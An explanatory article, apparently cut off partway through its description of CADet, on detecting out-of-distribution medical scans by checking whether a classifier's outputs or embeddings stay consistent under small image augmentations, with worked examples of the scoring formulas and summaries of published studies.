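# Detecting out-of-distribution medical images by checking whether a model's output stays consistent under augmentation

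## What is an out-of-distribution scan, and why does a model not notice one?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input does not resemble a model's training data before anyone acts on the model's output. In medical imaging, the model is usually a classifier, a neural network that takes a scan and returns one or more diagnoses from a fixed list. Scans that resemble the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and those that differ from it in type, in disease or in how a hospital acquired them are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The classifier returns a diagnosis for both, so if a clerk mislabels a file and a knee X-ray reaches a program for lung disease, the program will still return a lung diagnosis.

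Some safeguards make a harmless change to the scan, run the classifier again and treat a different answer as a warning. These checks exist because of how a classifier computes its confidence.

### From scan to probability

A network first turns a scan into a long list of numbers, its embedding, which summarises the image features that proved useful in training. A last layer combines these features into one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities:

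pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. For example, a chest classifier with three labels, pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lung) and normal, might give an X-ray the logits 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 9.41, and dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The largest probability is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the usual baseline measure of confidence. The gap between the two largest logits, here 1.5, is the logit margin.

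The division makes the probabilities sum to one for any image. It also removes the overall level of the logits, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Subtracting 7 from each logit in the example gives −5.0, −6.5 and −8.0, which produce the same three probabilities. A knee film could therefore produce far weaker evidence for every lung condition and still be classified as pneumonia at 79%. Softmax can represent uncertainty about which listed label is right (three equal logits give a third each), but it cannot represent the possibility that none of them is.

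In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem back to training. Training a network only to separate cats from dogs does not require it to learn the features that distinguish either from an airplane. In one test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. The network then placed pictures of dogs among the cats in its embedding, and a standard distance measure scored only 0.537 at separating the dogs from the three training classes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

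*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) showed mathematically that networks built from the most common components give arbitrarily high confidence far from anything in the training set. Far enough out in a given direction, such a network behaves as a single linear function, so the gaps between its logits keep growing. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) showed that the probability of one class tends to 1 as an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor. It is unclear how much this matters for scans. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) objected that such inputs are magnified training examples with no obvious counterpart among real images, and that deep networks filter for the features of their task. An image without those features should then get a lower confidence, as Hendrycks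 and Gimpel had observed when they proposed MSP as a baseline in 2016.

The opposite can happen with medical images. For *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name the instrument in video frames of human gallbladder surgery, then ran it on frames of robotic kidney surgery in pigs. When the classifier labelled a frame "grasper", its mean probability was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on the pig frames. The embeddings of the robotic instruments were close to those of the grasper, which had apparently become the default label for any tool that fitted no other class.

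### Wrong image, new disease, different scanner

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts OOD inputs into three categories by the mistake that produces them. Unrelated inputs are images that have nothing to do with the task, such as a photograph, an MRI slice or a wrist film sent to a chest X-ray model. Incorrectly prepared inputs show the right body part, but the image is blurred, has poor contrast, was taken from the side instead of the front, or was acquired under a changed protocol. The third category covers inputs that are missing from the training data because of selection bias, especially images of diseases absent from the training labels (unseen classes).

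Cao and colleagues then tested a range of detectors on each category. For chest X-rays, they trained on ten of the fourteen conditions in a large public collection and held back four, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Many detectors performed adequately on the unrelated and badly prepared images, but none was significantly more accurate than chance on the held-back diseases across the repeated trials. These results are from 2020, but the order of difficulty makes sense because a chest X-ray showing a pneumothorax is otherwise almost the same as an ordinary one.

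An acquisition shift is a change of scanner, protocol, staining or site that alters the image but not the possible diagnoses. It overlaps with Cao and colleagues' second category. Machine-learning papers usually class it as "covariate shift" and call the arrival of new classes "semantic shift". *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) finds these two categories too coarse for medicine. A chest CT slice and a low-contrast chest X-ray from patients with the same lung disease keep the same label, so both count as covariate shift. However, an X-ray classifier's output is meaningless for the CT slice but may still be usable for the X-ray. The paper therefore adds "contextual shift" for a change of imaging technique or body part. *DIsoN* (2025) also counts smaller differences, treating a skin photograph or breast ultrasound image as OOD if it contains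 a ruler or text annotation.

Papers also distinguish "near" from "far" OOD. Near OOD data is similar to the training data and therefore hard to detect, while far OOD data is plainly different. Usage is otherwise inconsistent, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), *COOkeD* (2025) and *MARVEL* (2026) each set the boundary between the two in a different place.

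| Source | "Near" OOD | "Far" OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Gutbrod and colleagues | Other tumour types, other instruments, brains with stroke lesions; also CT scans for an MRI model | Other organs or other medical fields |
| *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* | Classes left out of the same dataset | Another dataset with another type of image |
| *COOkeD* | New classes, similar appearance | New classes and changed appearance |
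| *MARVEL* | A new device, stain or imaging technique, in some cases with new classes | Everyday photographs |

A change of imaging technique therefore counts as near-OOD in one paper and far-OOD in another, so a claim that a method "detects near-OOD" means little unless the reader knows which images it was tested on.

Papers disagree about whether images with an acquisition shift should count as ID or OOD. *COOkeD* treats them as ID because the classifier ought to handle them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that such shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that medical training data can rarely cover the whole range because of privacy and the difficulty of acquiring images. Gutbrod and colleagues also want detectors tested on whether they can detect a change of scanner. Treating shifted images as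 OOD seems safer for a hospital, which cannot assume that its classifier generalises to a scanner on which nobody has tested it, but it causes false alarms when the classifier would have handled the image correctly.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each scan a score, and a threshold turns that score into a decision to accept or flag the scan. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the scans, without fixing a threshold. Suppose that a detector gives suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to four knee films, which it should flag, and 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to four chest films, which it should accept. The knee film has the higher score in thirteen of the sixteen possible knee-chest pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends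 to give higher scores to the scans it should accept. On the pig-surgery frames, the detectors that Gutbrod and colleagues built from the classifier's outputs averaged 0.34.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, measures a detector at a single threshold. If the threshold is set so that 95 of 100 chest films pass, and 30 of 100 knee films pass with them, the FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better. Other papers set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD images and count the familiar scans that the detector flags by mistake. The two versions can give very different figures for the same detector, so a figure is hard to use without knowing which version it follows. Gutbrod and colleagues define FPR95 the first way. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, MSP also passed an average of 92% of near-OOD images across their three benchmarks.

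Neither number measures the workload, which also depends on how common stray films are. If two of 1,000 X-rays are stray films, a detector that passes 95% of the proper chest films will raise about 50 false alarms and correctly flag at most two films.

### The knee study

Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, tested the case of the misdirected film. They took CheXnet, a widely used chest X-ray network, added an output for "no finding", and fine-tuned it on Chest X-ray 14, a collection of 112,120 films labelled for 14 findings. The network worked on crops of 224 × 224 pixels and recognised the findings with a mean AUROC of 0.83. For OOD images, they drew 3,860 test films from each of three public collections: IRMA, which covers many body parts and from which they removed the chest films; MURA, which covers bones of the upper limb; and Bone Age, which covers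 children's hands.

CheXnet on its own accepted every image in all three sets, for an AUROC of 0.5. Wollek and colleagues gave this baseline no rejection mechanism, which is how such classifiers are deployed, and any method that gives every image the same verdict scores 0.5 by definition. A detector that uses the largest logit as its score is a fairer test of the network's own outputs. It averaged 0.726, which is well above chance but still far from reliable.

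The study also shows that softmax's sum-to-one rule is only part of the explanation. A chest film can show several findings at once, so CheXnet passes each logit through a separate sigmoid function, and the resulting probabilities need not sum to one. The network could therefore have given all fifteen labels a low probability. But its training never rewarded that output, because every training film carried at least one of the labels, which included "no finding". As Li and colleagues describe, ordinary training never requires a model to judge whether an image belongs to the distribution it was trained on.

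Two remedies worked. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the training embeddings relative to their spread, averaged 0.982 over the three collections. Wollek and colleagues' own method, in-distribution voting, averaged 0.999. It adds OOD images to the training set with all fifteen labels set to zero, then accepts a new image only if at least one class score exceeds its threshold. The version that averaged 0.999 used 3,088 OOD training images, half of them everyday photographs and half radiographs from IRMA, so one of the three test sets came from a collection already used in training. With photographs alone, the average fell to 0.913, below the Mahalanobis distance. These 2023 results are for images of the wrong body part, a category that Cao and colleagues had found comparatively easy to detect, and they cannot be assumed to hold for an unseen lung disease.

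### Unfamiliar, misread or tampered with

Papers on reliability often merge three tasks. OOD detection flags scans that come from outside the training distribution. Failure detection flags wrong predictions, wherever the scan came from. Adversarial detection flags images that someone has slightly altered to make the model err.

The low-contrast chest X-ray that Hong and colleagues describe is OOD for a classifier trained on films of normal contrast. But it keeps many of the usual features, so the classifier may still report the lung disease correctly. If it does, flagging the film is correct for OOD detection but a false alarm for failure detection. Classifiers also commonly misread ID scans. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a network to tell Alzheimer's patients from cognitively normal people on one type of brain MRI. On held-out scans from the same source, it reached an F1 score (a balance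 of missed cases and false alarms) of 73.65 out of 100. Many of its mistakes were on ID scans, which an OOD detector should not flag.

An adversarial input fits neither description well. It may be a familiar kind of scan, from the usual scanner, showing a disease on the list, but an attacker has changed each pixel by an amount too small to see, calculated to push the network towards a wrong answer.

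A score can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so Kalita and Singh (2026) test the three separately in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, mostly on natural images. They registered a prediction for each task before running the adversarial and OOD experiments. When a paper reports one pooled figure for "reliability", it helps to know which of the tasks contributed the easy cases.

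### Asking the same question twice

MSP, the logit margin and the Mahalanobis distance all come from a single pass of the unaltered image through the network, so they give no direct evidence of how a slight change to the image would affect the answer. Measuring that effect requires altering the image and running the network again.

An augmentation is a deliberate change to an image, such as rotating it by two degrees, adding a little noise or slightly increasing its brightness. The altered image is called a view, and running a trained model on several views of one scan is called test-time augmentation (TTA). Many people use TTA to improve accuracy by averaging the predictions, but it also shows how much those predictions differ. A disagreement score is any number that rises as they differ more.

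Such scores rely on the expectation that a chest film should get the same diagnosis before and after a small alteration, since a two-degree rotation doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. Developers commonly include rotated and brightened copies of the training images, with their labels unchanged, so the network learns to give these copies the same answer. It has had no such training on knee images. Because the network learned its boundaries between "effusion" and "pneumonia" from chest films, their position is arbitrary for knee images, and a small alteration may move a knee image across one.

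The consistency check may also miss an unfamiliar image. If the image lies deep inside the region that the network assigns to one class, as the robotic instruments did among the graspers, mild alterations will probably change neither the label nor the high confidence.

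## How is disagreement between predictions turned into a score?

A consistency check turns several outputs into a verdict on the scan in five steps:

1. Choose K augmentations that should leave the diagnosis unchanged.
2. Apply each one to the scan, and run the trained classifier on the original and on all K views. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
3. Compare the K + 1 outputs, either as labels or as probabilities.
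4. Reduce the comparison to one disagreement score.
5. Flag the scan if its score exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand on held-out ID scans.

Kalita and Singh, for example, use six augmentations: a two-degree rotation, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Each image therefore needs seven passes through the network. Some other methods compare embeddings instead of outputs in the third step. The choice of formula in the fourth step matters a good deal, because two reasonable formulas can rank the same scans in opposite orders.

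### Three scans, four outputs each

Suppose that a classifier separates pneumonia from normal, and that a developer runs it on the original and three augmented views of three chest films. It gives these probabilities of pneumonia, with the original first:

- Scan A: 0.90, 0.88, 0.92, 0.90
- Scan B: 0.95, 0.30, 0.85, 0.40
- Scan C: 0.625, 0.625, 0.625, 0.625

The simplest score is the variance across views. Let pₖ,c be the probability of class c in output k, and let V be the number of outputs, here four. The mean prediction is p̄c = (1/V) Σₖ pₖ,c, and the variance is

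Var(c) = (1/V) Σₖ (pₖ,c − p̄c)²

Scan A has a mean of 0.90 and a variance of 0.0002. B and C share a mean of 0.625, but B's variance is 0.078 and C's is zero. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* (Ziaee and Ovens, 2026) gives an equivalent formula, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Some software divides by V − 1 instead of V, which would raise B's variance to 0.104, so a threshold tuned on one implementation may be wrong for another. With more than two classes, each class has its own variance, and the developer has to either add the variances or use only the predicted class's variance.

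Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. It is zero if one class gets everything, and for two classes it peaks at ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), when each gets half. The entropy of the mean prediction is

H(p̄) = −Σc p̄c ln p̄c

This comes to 0.33 for A and 0.66 for both B and C, even though B's outputs contradict one another and C's are identical. Papers often report this value as "predictive entropy". It is a sensible measure of overall uncertainty, but it does not measure disagreement.

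Mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the average entropy of the separate outputs:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/V) Σₖ H(pₖ)

B's four outputs have entropies of 0.20, 0.61, 0.42 and 0.67, which average 0.476. Its mutual information is therefore 0.662 − 0.476, or about 0.19. Each of C's outputs has an entropy of 0.662, so C's mutual information is zero. In information theory, mutual information measures how much one would learn about the predicted label, on average, from being told which view went into the network. The same quantity is also called the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

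The Bhattacharyya coefficient compares two predictions, p and q, directly:

BC(p, q) = Σc √(pc qc)

The Bhattacharyya coefficient is 1 for identical predictions and 0 for predictions that put all their probability on different classes. Between the predictions for B's original and its first augmented view, it is √(0.95 × 0.30) + √(0.05 × 0.70), or 0.72. Its average over the three comparisons with the original is 0.83, and subtracting this from 1 gives a disagreement score of 0.17. The coefficient can also measure the overlap between two histograms, one of the top class's probabilities across the views and one of the runner-up's. In that version a high value signals uncertainty, so the direction of the score depends on which version a paper uses.

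### Label stability and the consistency score

Kalita and Singh's three quantities all take the original image as the reference. Label stability (LS) is the share of augmented views that keep the original label. Confidence deviation (CD) is the average change in the top probability. The consistency score (CS) is a weighted sum of the two:

LS = (1/K) Σₖ 1[ŷₖ = ŷ₀]

CD = (1/K) Σₖ |c₀ − cₖ|

CS = α LS + (1 − α)(1 − CD)

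Here ŷ₀ and c₀ are the predicted label and top probability for the original image, and ŷₖ and cₖ are those for view k. The bracketed term is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. The weight α is 0.5 by default.

The model labels B's original image pneumonia, and only one of its three views gets the same label, so its label stability is 1/3. The top probabilities of the views are 0.70 (normal), 0.85 (pneumonia) and 0.60 (normal). They differ from 0.95 by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.35, so the confidence deviation is 0.23 and the consistency score is 0.55.

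Kalita and Singh point out that confidence deviation ignores which class has the highest probability. If an augmentation changed a film's prediction from 95% pneumonia to 95% normal, confidence deviation would not increase, although label stability would change. Label stability misses a drop in confidence from 95% to 51% if the predicted class stays the same. Adding the two measures covers both cases, but the sum doesn't show which one occurred. With six augmentations, a scan with one changed label and no change in confidence scores 0.917, as does a scan with no changed labels and an average confidence shift of 17 percentage points. Kalita and Singh therefore always report both components alongside the sum.

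Label stability compares each augmented copy's prediction with the original image's, so the score depends on which prediction belongs to the original. Suppose a model classifies an original image and three augmented copies, and predicts pneumonia for three of the four and normal for the other. Label stability is 2/3 if the original is one of the three predicted as pneumonia, but 0 if it is the one predicted as normal. Variance and mutual information don't depend on which prediction belongs to the original.

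| Quantity | Scan A | Scan B | Scan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP on the original | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.625 |
| Variance across views | 0.0002 | 0.078 | 0 |
| Entropy of the mean (nats) | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Mean Bhattacharyya coefficient with the original | 0.9996 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Label stability | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Confidence deviation | 0.013 | 0.23 | 0 |
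| Consistency score | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1 |

Scan C looks perfectly consistent, slightly more so than A, even though the classifier barely favours pneumonia. MSP reverses the order, with B the most confident and C the least. A hospital that relied on disagreement alone would accept C, and one that relied on MSP alone would accept B. Real scans like B may be too rare to justify the extra passes, and in Kalita and Singh's own tests the consistency score was worse than MSP at detecting errors on clean images.

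All these formulas assume that the classes are mutually exclusive. A chest classifier like CheXNet, which scores every finding separately, needs one calculation per finding. The developer must then decide whether a single unstable finding is enough to flag the image.

### Setting the threshold

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. Researchers usually compute the score on in-distribution scans that the network did not train on, then choose a cut-off that only a small share of those scans exceeds.

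Kalita and Singh give a version of this rule with a guarantee. They use it to certify that their augmentations will not change an image's label, but the argument works for any score. A developer chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate β, sorts the scores of n held-out scans from smallest to largest, and sets the threshold at the score in position m = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − β)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 scans and a rate of 5%, m is 951. If a new scan comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks, so it will exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. The rule needs no diagnoses, so the developer can use a hospital's unlabelled scans.

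The guarantee limits only false alarms, not the number of OOD scans that fall below the threshold. It no longer holds after a change of scanner, because new scans don't come from the same source as the held-out ones. If the alarm rate then jumps, the detector may be picking up the acquisition shift, whether or not that shift affects the diagnoses.

Label stability also allows only a few thresholds, because with six augmentations it can take only seven values. If the label changes under at least one augmentation for 8% of ID scans and under at least two for 3%, the developer can choose a false-alarm rate of 8% or 3%, but not 5%. Scores based on probabilities can take many more values, so they mostly avoid this problem.

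### When the output is a mask

Many medical models perform segmentation, which means they assign a label, such as tumour or background, to every pixel of an image or every voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) of a volume. The resulting map of labels is called a mask.

Rotating a brain scan by 18 degrees should not change the diagnosis, but it should rotate the mask, the model's outline of the tumour, by the same angle. Comparing the new mask directly with the original would count the rotation itself as disagreement. The developer therefore has to apply the inverse transformation to the new mask first, here a rotation of 18 degrees the other way. Changes in brightness or noise don't move anything in the image, so they need no inverse. The test-time augmentation tool in MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging, inverts the spatial changes before it combines the masks,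 and it requires every random transformation to have an inverse.

Once the masks line up, the variance formula applies to each voxel separately. A voxel that three of four masks label as tumour has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.25. With several labels, the calculation has to treat each class separately because the label numbers are arbitrary, so a change from artery 1 to artery 9 is no larger than a change from artery 1 to artery 2.

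Reversing the augmentation can itself create disagreement between predictions. Bisbal, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware automated labeling of intracranial arteries using deep learning*, labelled nine brain arteries in MRI scans of 35 people, with voxels about half a millimetre wide. For each scan they made seven predictions under random rotations of up to 18 degrees and shifts of up to five voxels, reversed the movements, and computed the standard deviation at every voxel. A rotated voxel grid does not line up with the original, so ordinary software has to interpolate, which can give voxels at the edge of a vessel the wrong label. Thin arteries have a large share of their voxels at an edge. To avoid this problem, they moved the coordinates of each vessel voxel through the transformation, rounded them to the nearest voxel in the augmented prediction, and copied the label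 from there. This left only minor errors where two labels met.

They also gave their networks a black-and-white map of the vessels instead of the MRI intensities, to make the results less sensitive to the scanner. This is sensible for labelling arteries, but for OOD detection it probably discards much of the evidence of an acquisition shift, because a change in brightness or contrast that leaves the vessel map intact cannot affect any of the seven predictions.

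Overlap is an alternative to voxelwise variance. The Dice coefficient of two masks, M₁ and M₂, is

Dice = 2|M₁ ∩ M₂| / (|M₁| + |M₂|)

where the bars count voxels. If two masks have 100 voxels each and share 80, the Dice coefficient is 0.8. Researchers normally use it to compare a prediction with an expert's outline, but it can also compare the masks from two views. Averaging it over all pairs and subtracting the result from 1 gives a disagreement score. The formula fails if both masks are empty, because it divides zero by zero. A developer who counts that case as full agreement will accept an OOD scan in which the model finds nothing from any angle.

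Overlap gives one number per pair of masks, but a variance map may hold millions of values, and every way of condensing them into a score has a drawback. Suppose two scans each contain one million voxels. In the first, which is unfamiliar, the model finds a lesion of 1,000 voxels in half the views and misses it in the others, so each of those voxels has a variance of 0.25. In the second, which is familiar, the model outlines a large organ correctly, but 20,000 voxels along the organ's edge have a variance of 0.05. Averaged over the whole volume, the variance is 0.00025 for the unfamiliar scan and 0.001 for the familiar one, so the familiar scan gets a score four times as high. Taking the maximum instead would make the score depend on a single voxel, which could lie on an organ's edge, and averaging only inside the predicted structure is impossible if the model predicts none.

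In *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) compute a score without using an uncertainty map. They measure the volume of the structure in each prediction and divide the standard deviation of the volumes by their mean. For volumes of 10, 11, 9 and 10 millilitres, this "volume variation coefficient" is 0.07. Dividing by the mean keeps large organs from scoring higher just because of their size, but two masks of equal volume would count as perfect agreement even if they were in different parts of the brain.

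### Where the method came from

Using TTA to measure uncertainty in medical images goes back to work on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Developers normally use dropout only during training. If it stays on at test time, each pass uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the predictions indicates uncertainty.

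In 2018, Murat Seçkin Ayhan and Philipp Berens, two members of that team, changed the image instead. Kurz, Hauser and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, report that Ayhan and Berens ran a network on 128 augmented versions of each retinal photograph, made by cropping, resizing and changing colours. Their score was the interquartile range of the predictions, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A few extreme predictions have little effect on this range, which helps if one augmentation spoils the image, but the score also misses a change that appears in only a few versions. When Ayhan and Berens referred the most uncertain cases to a doctor, the network's AUROC on the remaining cases improved.

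Wang and colleagues then supplied a mathematical account. They treat a scan as one draw from a random process of acquisition. Had the patient lain at a slightly different angle, or had the electronic noise fallen differently, the scanner would have recorded a different image of the same anatomy:

X = Tβ(X₀) + e

X is the recorded scan and X₀ is a hidden image in some reference position. Tβ is a spatial transformation with parameters β, such as an angle, and e is noise. The values of β and e for a given scan are unknown, so Wang and colleagues draw them at random from distributions chosen to match the application. In a slice through a fetal brain, for instance, the head can point in any direction, so every angle is equally likely. For each draw, they subtract the noise, undo the transformation to get a candidate for X₀, run the network on it, and move the resulting mask back into the position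 of X.

After N draws, the most frequent label becomes the final prediction, and the entropy of the label frequencies measures the uncertainty:

H ≈ −Σₘ p̂ₘ ln p̂ₘ

where p̂ₘ is the share of draws that gave label m. This is not the same as the entropy of the mean prediction, because it discards the probabilities and keeps only the winning labels. Scan B, with two outputs of each label, would get 0.69, and scan C would get zero. Wang and colleagues preferred entropy to variance because variance describes a distribution with several peaks poorly.

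In tests on MRI scans of fetal brains and brain tumours, the test-time augmentation (TTA) score estimated uncertainty better than dropout alone and helped reduce confident errors. Because these tests measured how well uncertainty tracked segmentation errors, they support using TTA to detect failures but provide little evidence about whether it can recognise an out-of-distribution scan.

### Can it signal unfamiliarity at all?

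Wang and colleagues call this uncertainty "aleatoric" in their paper's title, as Ayhan and Berens had in theirs. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a faint shadow that could be early pneumonia or nothing. More training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, and suitable training data would reduce it.

Dünger, Mäusel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology*, distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by picturing patients as points on a map. Aleatoric uncertainty is high where patients with different outcomes overlap, and epistemic uncertainty is high where there are few or no points. An OOD scan falls in an empty part of the map. Ziaee and Ovens likewise count poor generalisation to unseen domains as a source of epistemic uncertainty. If TTA measures only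 aleatoric uncertainty, it should be unsuitable for OOD detection.

The argument for that conclusion is that TTA changes the image but not the model. One can find out what a model has not learned by training several networks on the same data and checking whether they disagree about a new scan, or by approximating this with dropout. Running one network on many views cannot show that another network, equally good on the training data, would have given a different diagnosis. The label is still used, and *A generalized deep learning framework for whole-slide image segmentation and analysis* (2021) applies it to the variance over rotations and flips of tissue slides.

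However, that label seems too narrow given Wang and colleagues' own assumption that the correct diagnosis of a whole image stays the same under the transformations. If two views get different diagnoses, at least one must then be wrong, and training on more rotated images might correct it. An error that more training can remove is epistemic by definition. Conversely, a network that had learned to ignore rotation completely would give the same output for every rotated view of an ambiguous film, so its rotation score would be zero even though the film was still ambiguous, as with scan C. The score therefore depends partly on how well the network has learned to ignore the augmentation, which a chest classifier was not trained to do on knees.

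The aleatoric reading is still partly right, because noise and blur remove evidence, and even an ideal classifier might then change its answer on a borderline image. The disagreement score probably reflects both ambiguity in the image and gaps in the network's training, in proportions that depend on the augmentation and the network.

The mathematics also does not guarantee a high score for an OOD scan. Wang and colleagues assume that undoing a transformation produces an image within the range that the recorded scans already cover. A knee film given to a chest classifier breaks this assumption, because rotating it by two degrees still leaves a knee film, and the formula then averages over outputs that have no medical meaning. Mutual information is also easy to misinterpret. When it is computed over several trained networks, researchers commonly interpret it as the epistemic part of the uncertainty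 and the mean entropy as the aleatoric part. The formula is the same for several views of one image, but B's value of 0.19 then shows only that the prediction depends on the view, and does not imply that another network would disagree.

Early medical evidence is sparse, as only four of the 22 studies that Kurz and colleagues selected from 2016 to 2021 used TTA. In one of the four, Combalia and colleagues (2020) ran 100 passes on skin photographs with TTA, dropout or both, and detected OOD images best with both. This suggests that altering the image adds information that altering the network doesn't, although it doesn't establish that TTA would be adequate by itself. Bisbal and colleagues found high variation at ambiguous anatomy, at diseased vessels and where the manual labels were inconsistent. Ambiguous anatomy fits the aleatoric description, but an unusual diseased vessel, in a collection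 of 35 people, may have had too few similar examples in the training data. The score was high in both cases, so a doctor who receives a flagged scan still has to work out whether it is unfamiliar to the model or just hard to read.

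## How is disagreement between internal representations measured?

A classifier's last layer reduces an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers to a handful of logits, discarding most of the detail, so an augmentation can move the embedding a long way without changing the prediction. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) prove in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that an alteration that leaves the embedding unchanged must also leave the output unchanged, but that the converse does not hold. Scan C could therefore have had four quite different embeddings even though its four outputs were identical.

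### Embedding drift

Embedding drift is the average distance between the embedding of the original image and the embeddings of its views. The usual measure is based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings:

cos(z₀, zₖ) = (z₀ · zₖ) / (‖z₀‖ ‖zₖ‖)

drift = (1/K) Σₖ [1 − cos(z₀, zₖ)]

Here z₀ is the embedding of the original image and zₖ is the embedding of view k. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and the bars mean length. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

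Suppose a network represents a chest film as three numbers. Its last layer uses the first as the logit for pneumonia and the second as the logit for normal, and ignores the third. The original film has the embedding (4, 3, 0), which gives pneumonia a probability of 73%. A slightly noisy view has the embedding (4, 3, 5). Its logits are the same, so every score based on outputs shows perfect agreement, but the cosine similarity is 25 / (5 × 7.07), or 0.71, and the drift (one minus the cosine similarity) is 0.29. A brighter view has the embedding (8, 6, 0). It points in the same direction as the original, so its drift is zero, although the probability of pneumonia has risen to 88%. Both views are at a straight-line distance of 5 from the original.

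Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, which may be informative. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026), images whose views disagreed more had shorter embeddings. Length alone, from a single forward pass, separated ImageNet photographs from chest X-rays, retinal scans and galaxy images with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.95. However, telling an X-ray from a photograph is easy, and hospitals would not need a detector to do it.

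A drift of 0.05 is hard to interpret unless we know how far apart the network places two unrelated images, so Kvinge and colleagues divide the drift by the average distance between different images. Drift also varies widely between networks, even on familiar images. Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, rotated 256 × 256 pixel patches from 363 kidney cancer slides in steps of 15 degrees and ran them through twelve large pathology networks. The average cosine distance between original and rotated patches ranged from 0.016 to 0.145 across the networks, so a threshold tuned on one would not work on another. Networks whose training had included rotated images drifted significantly less. Drift was greatest near 45 degrees and the other diagonal angles, probably because rotation changed what was in the corners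 of the patch, so some of the drift came from the alteration procedure itself.

An embedding can also retain little information about a small abnormality. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) added faint lung-like patterns to X-rays from three collections and tried to detect them from the whole-image embeddings of five large networks. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.59. Features from the affected patch gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 wherever the whole-image embedding was near chance. If a small, unfamiliar lesion barely affects the embedding, it will probably not affect the embedding's drift much either.

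### Contrastive learning

Ordinary training does not require a network to keep its embeddings stable under augmentation. In *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (2019), a classifier trained on augmented photographs learned its task well, but its internal representations were no more stable under augmentation than the raw pixels. The embeddings of familiar images may therefore change so much that unfamiliar images do not stand out.

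Contrastive learning trains for stability directly, and it needs no diagnoses. The developer makes two random views of every image in a batch. Training then moves the embeddings of two views of the same image closer together and those of different images further apart. For one image, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

L = −ln [exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)]

where s₊ is the cosine similarity of the image's two views, and the sum covers that pair and all comparisons with other images. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. This is the softmax formula again, with images in place of diagnoses. Suppose that an image's own views have a similarity of 0.9, that its similarities to views of another image are 0.2 and 0.1, and that τ is 0.1. The loss is then about 0.001. If its own views had a similarity of only 0.3, the loss would be 0.41, and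 training would change the weights to bring them together.

Kvinge and colleagues compared four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and found that mirroring the images changed the internal representations of the contrastively trained network much less than those of the other three.

### CADet, step by step

Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) built a detector on this kind of training in *CADet*. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet without using the labels. CADet then scores a new image as follows:

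1. Make 50 random views of the image by flipping it horizontally and cropping it to three-quarters of its area.
2. Compute the average cosine similarity between these views, m_in.
3. Make 50 views of each of 300 held-out ImageNet images, and compute their average similarity to the views of the new image, m_out.
4. Add the two with a weight: score = m_in + γ m_out. A low score is suspicious.

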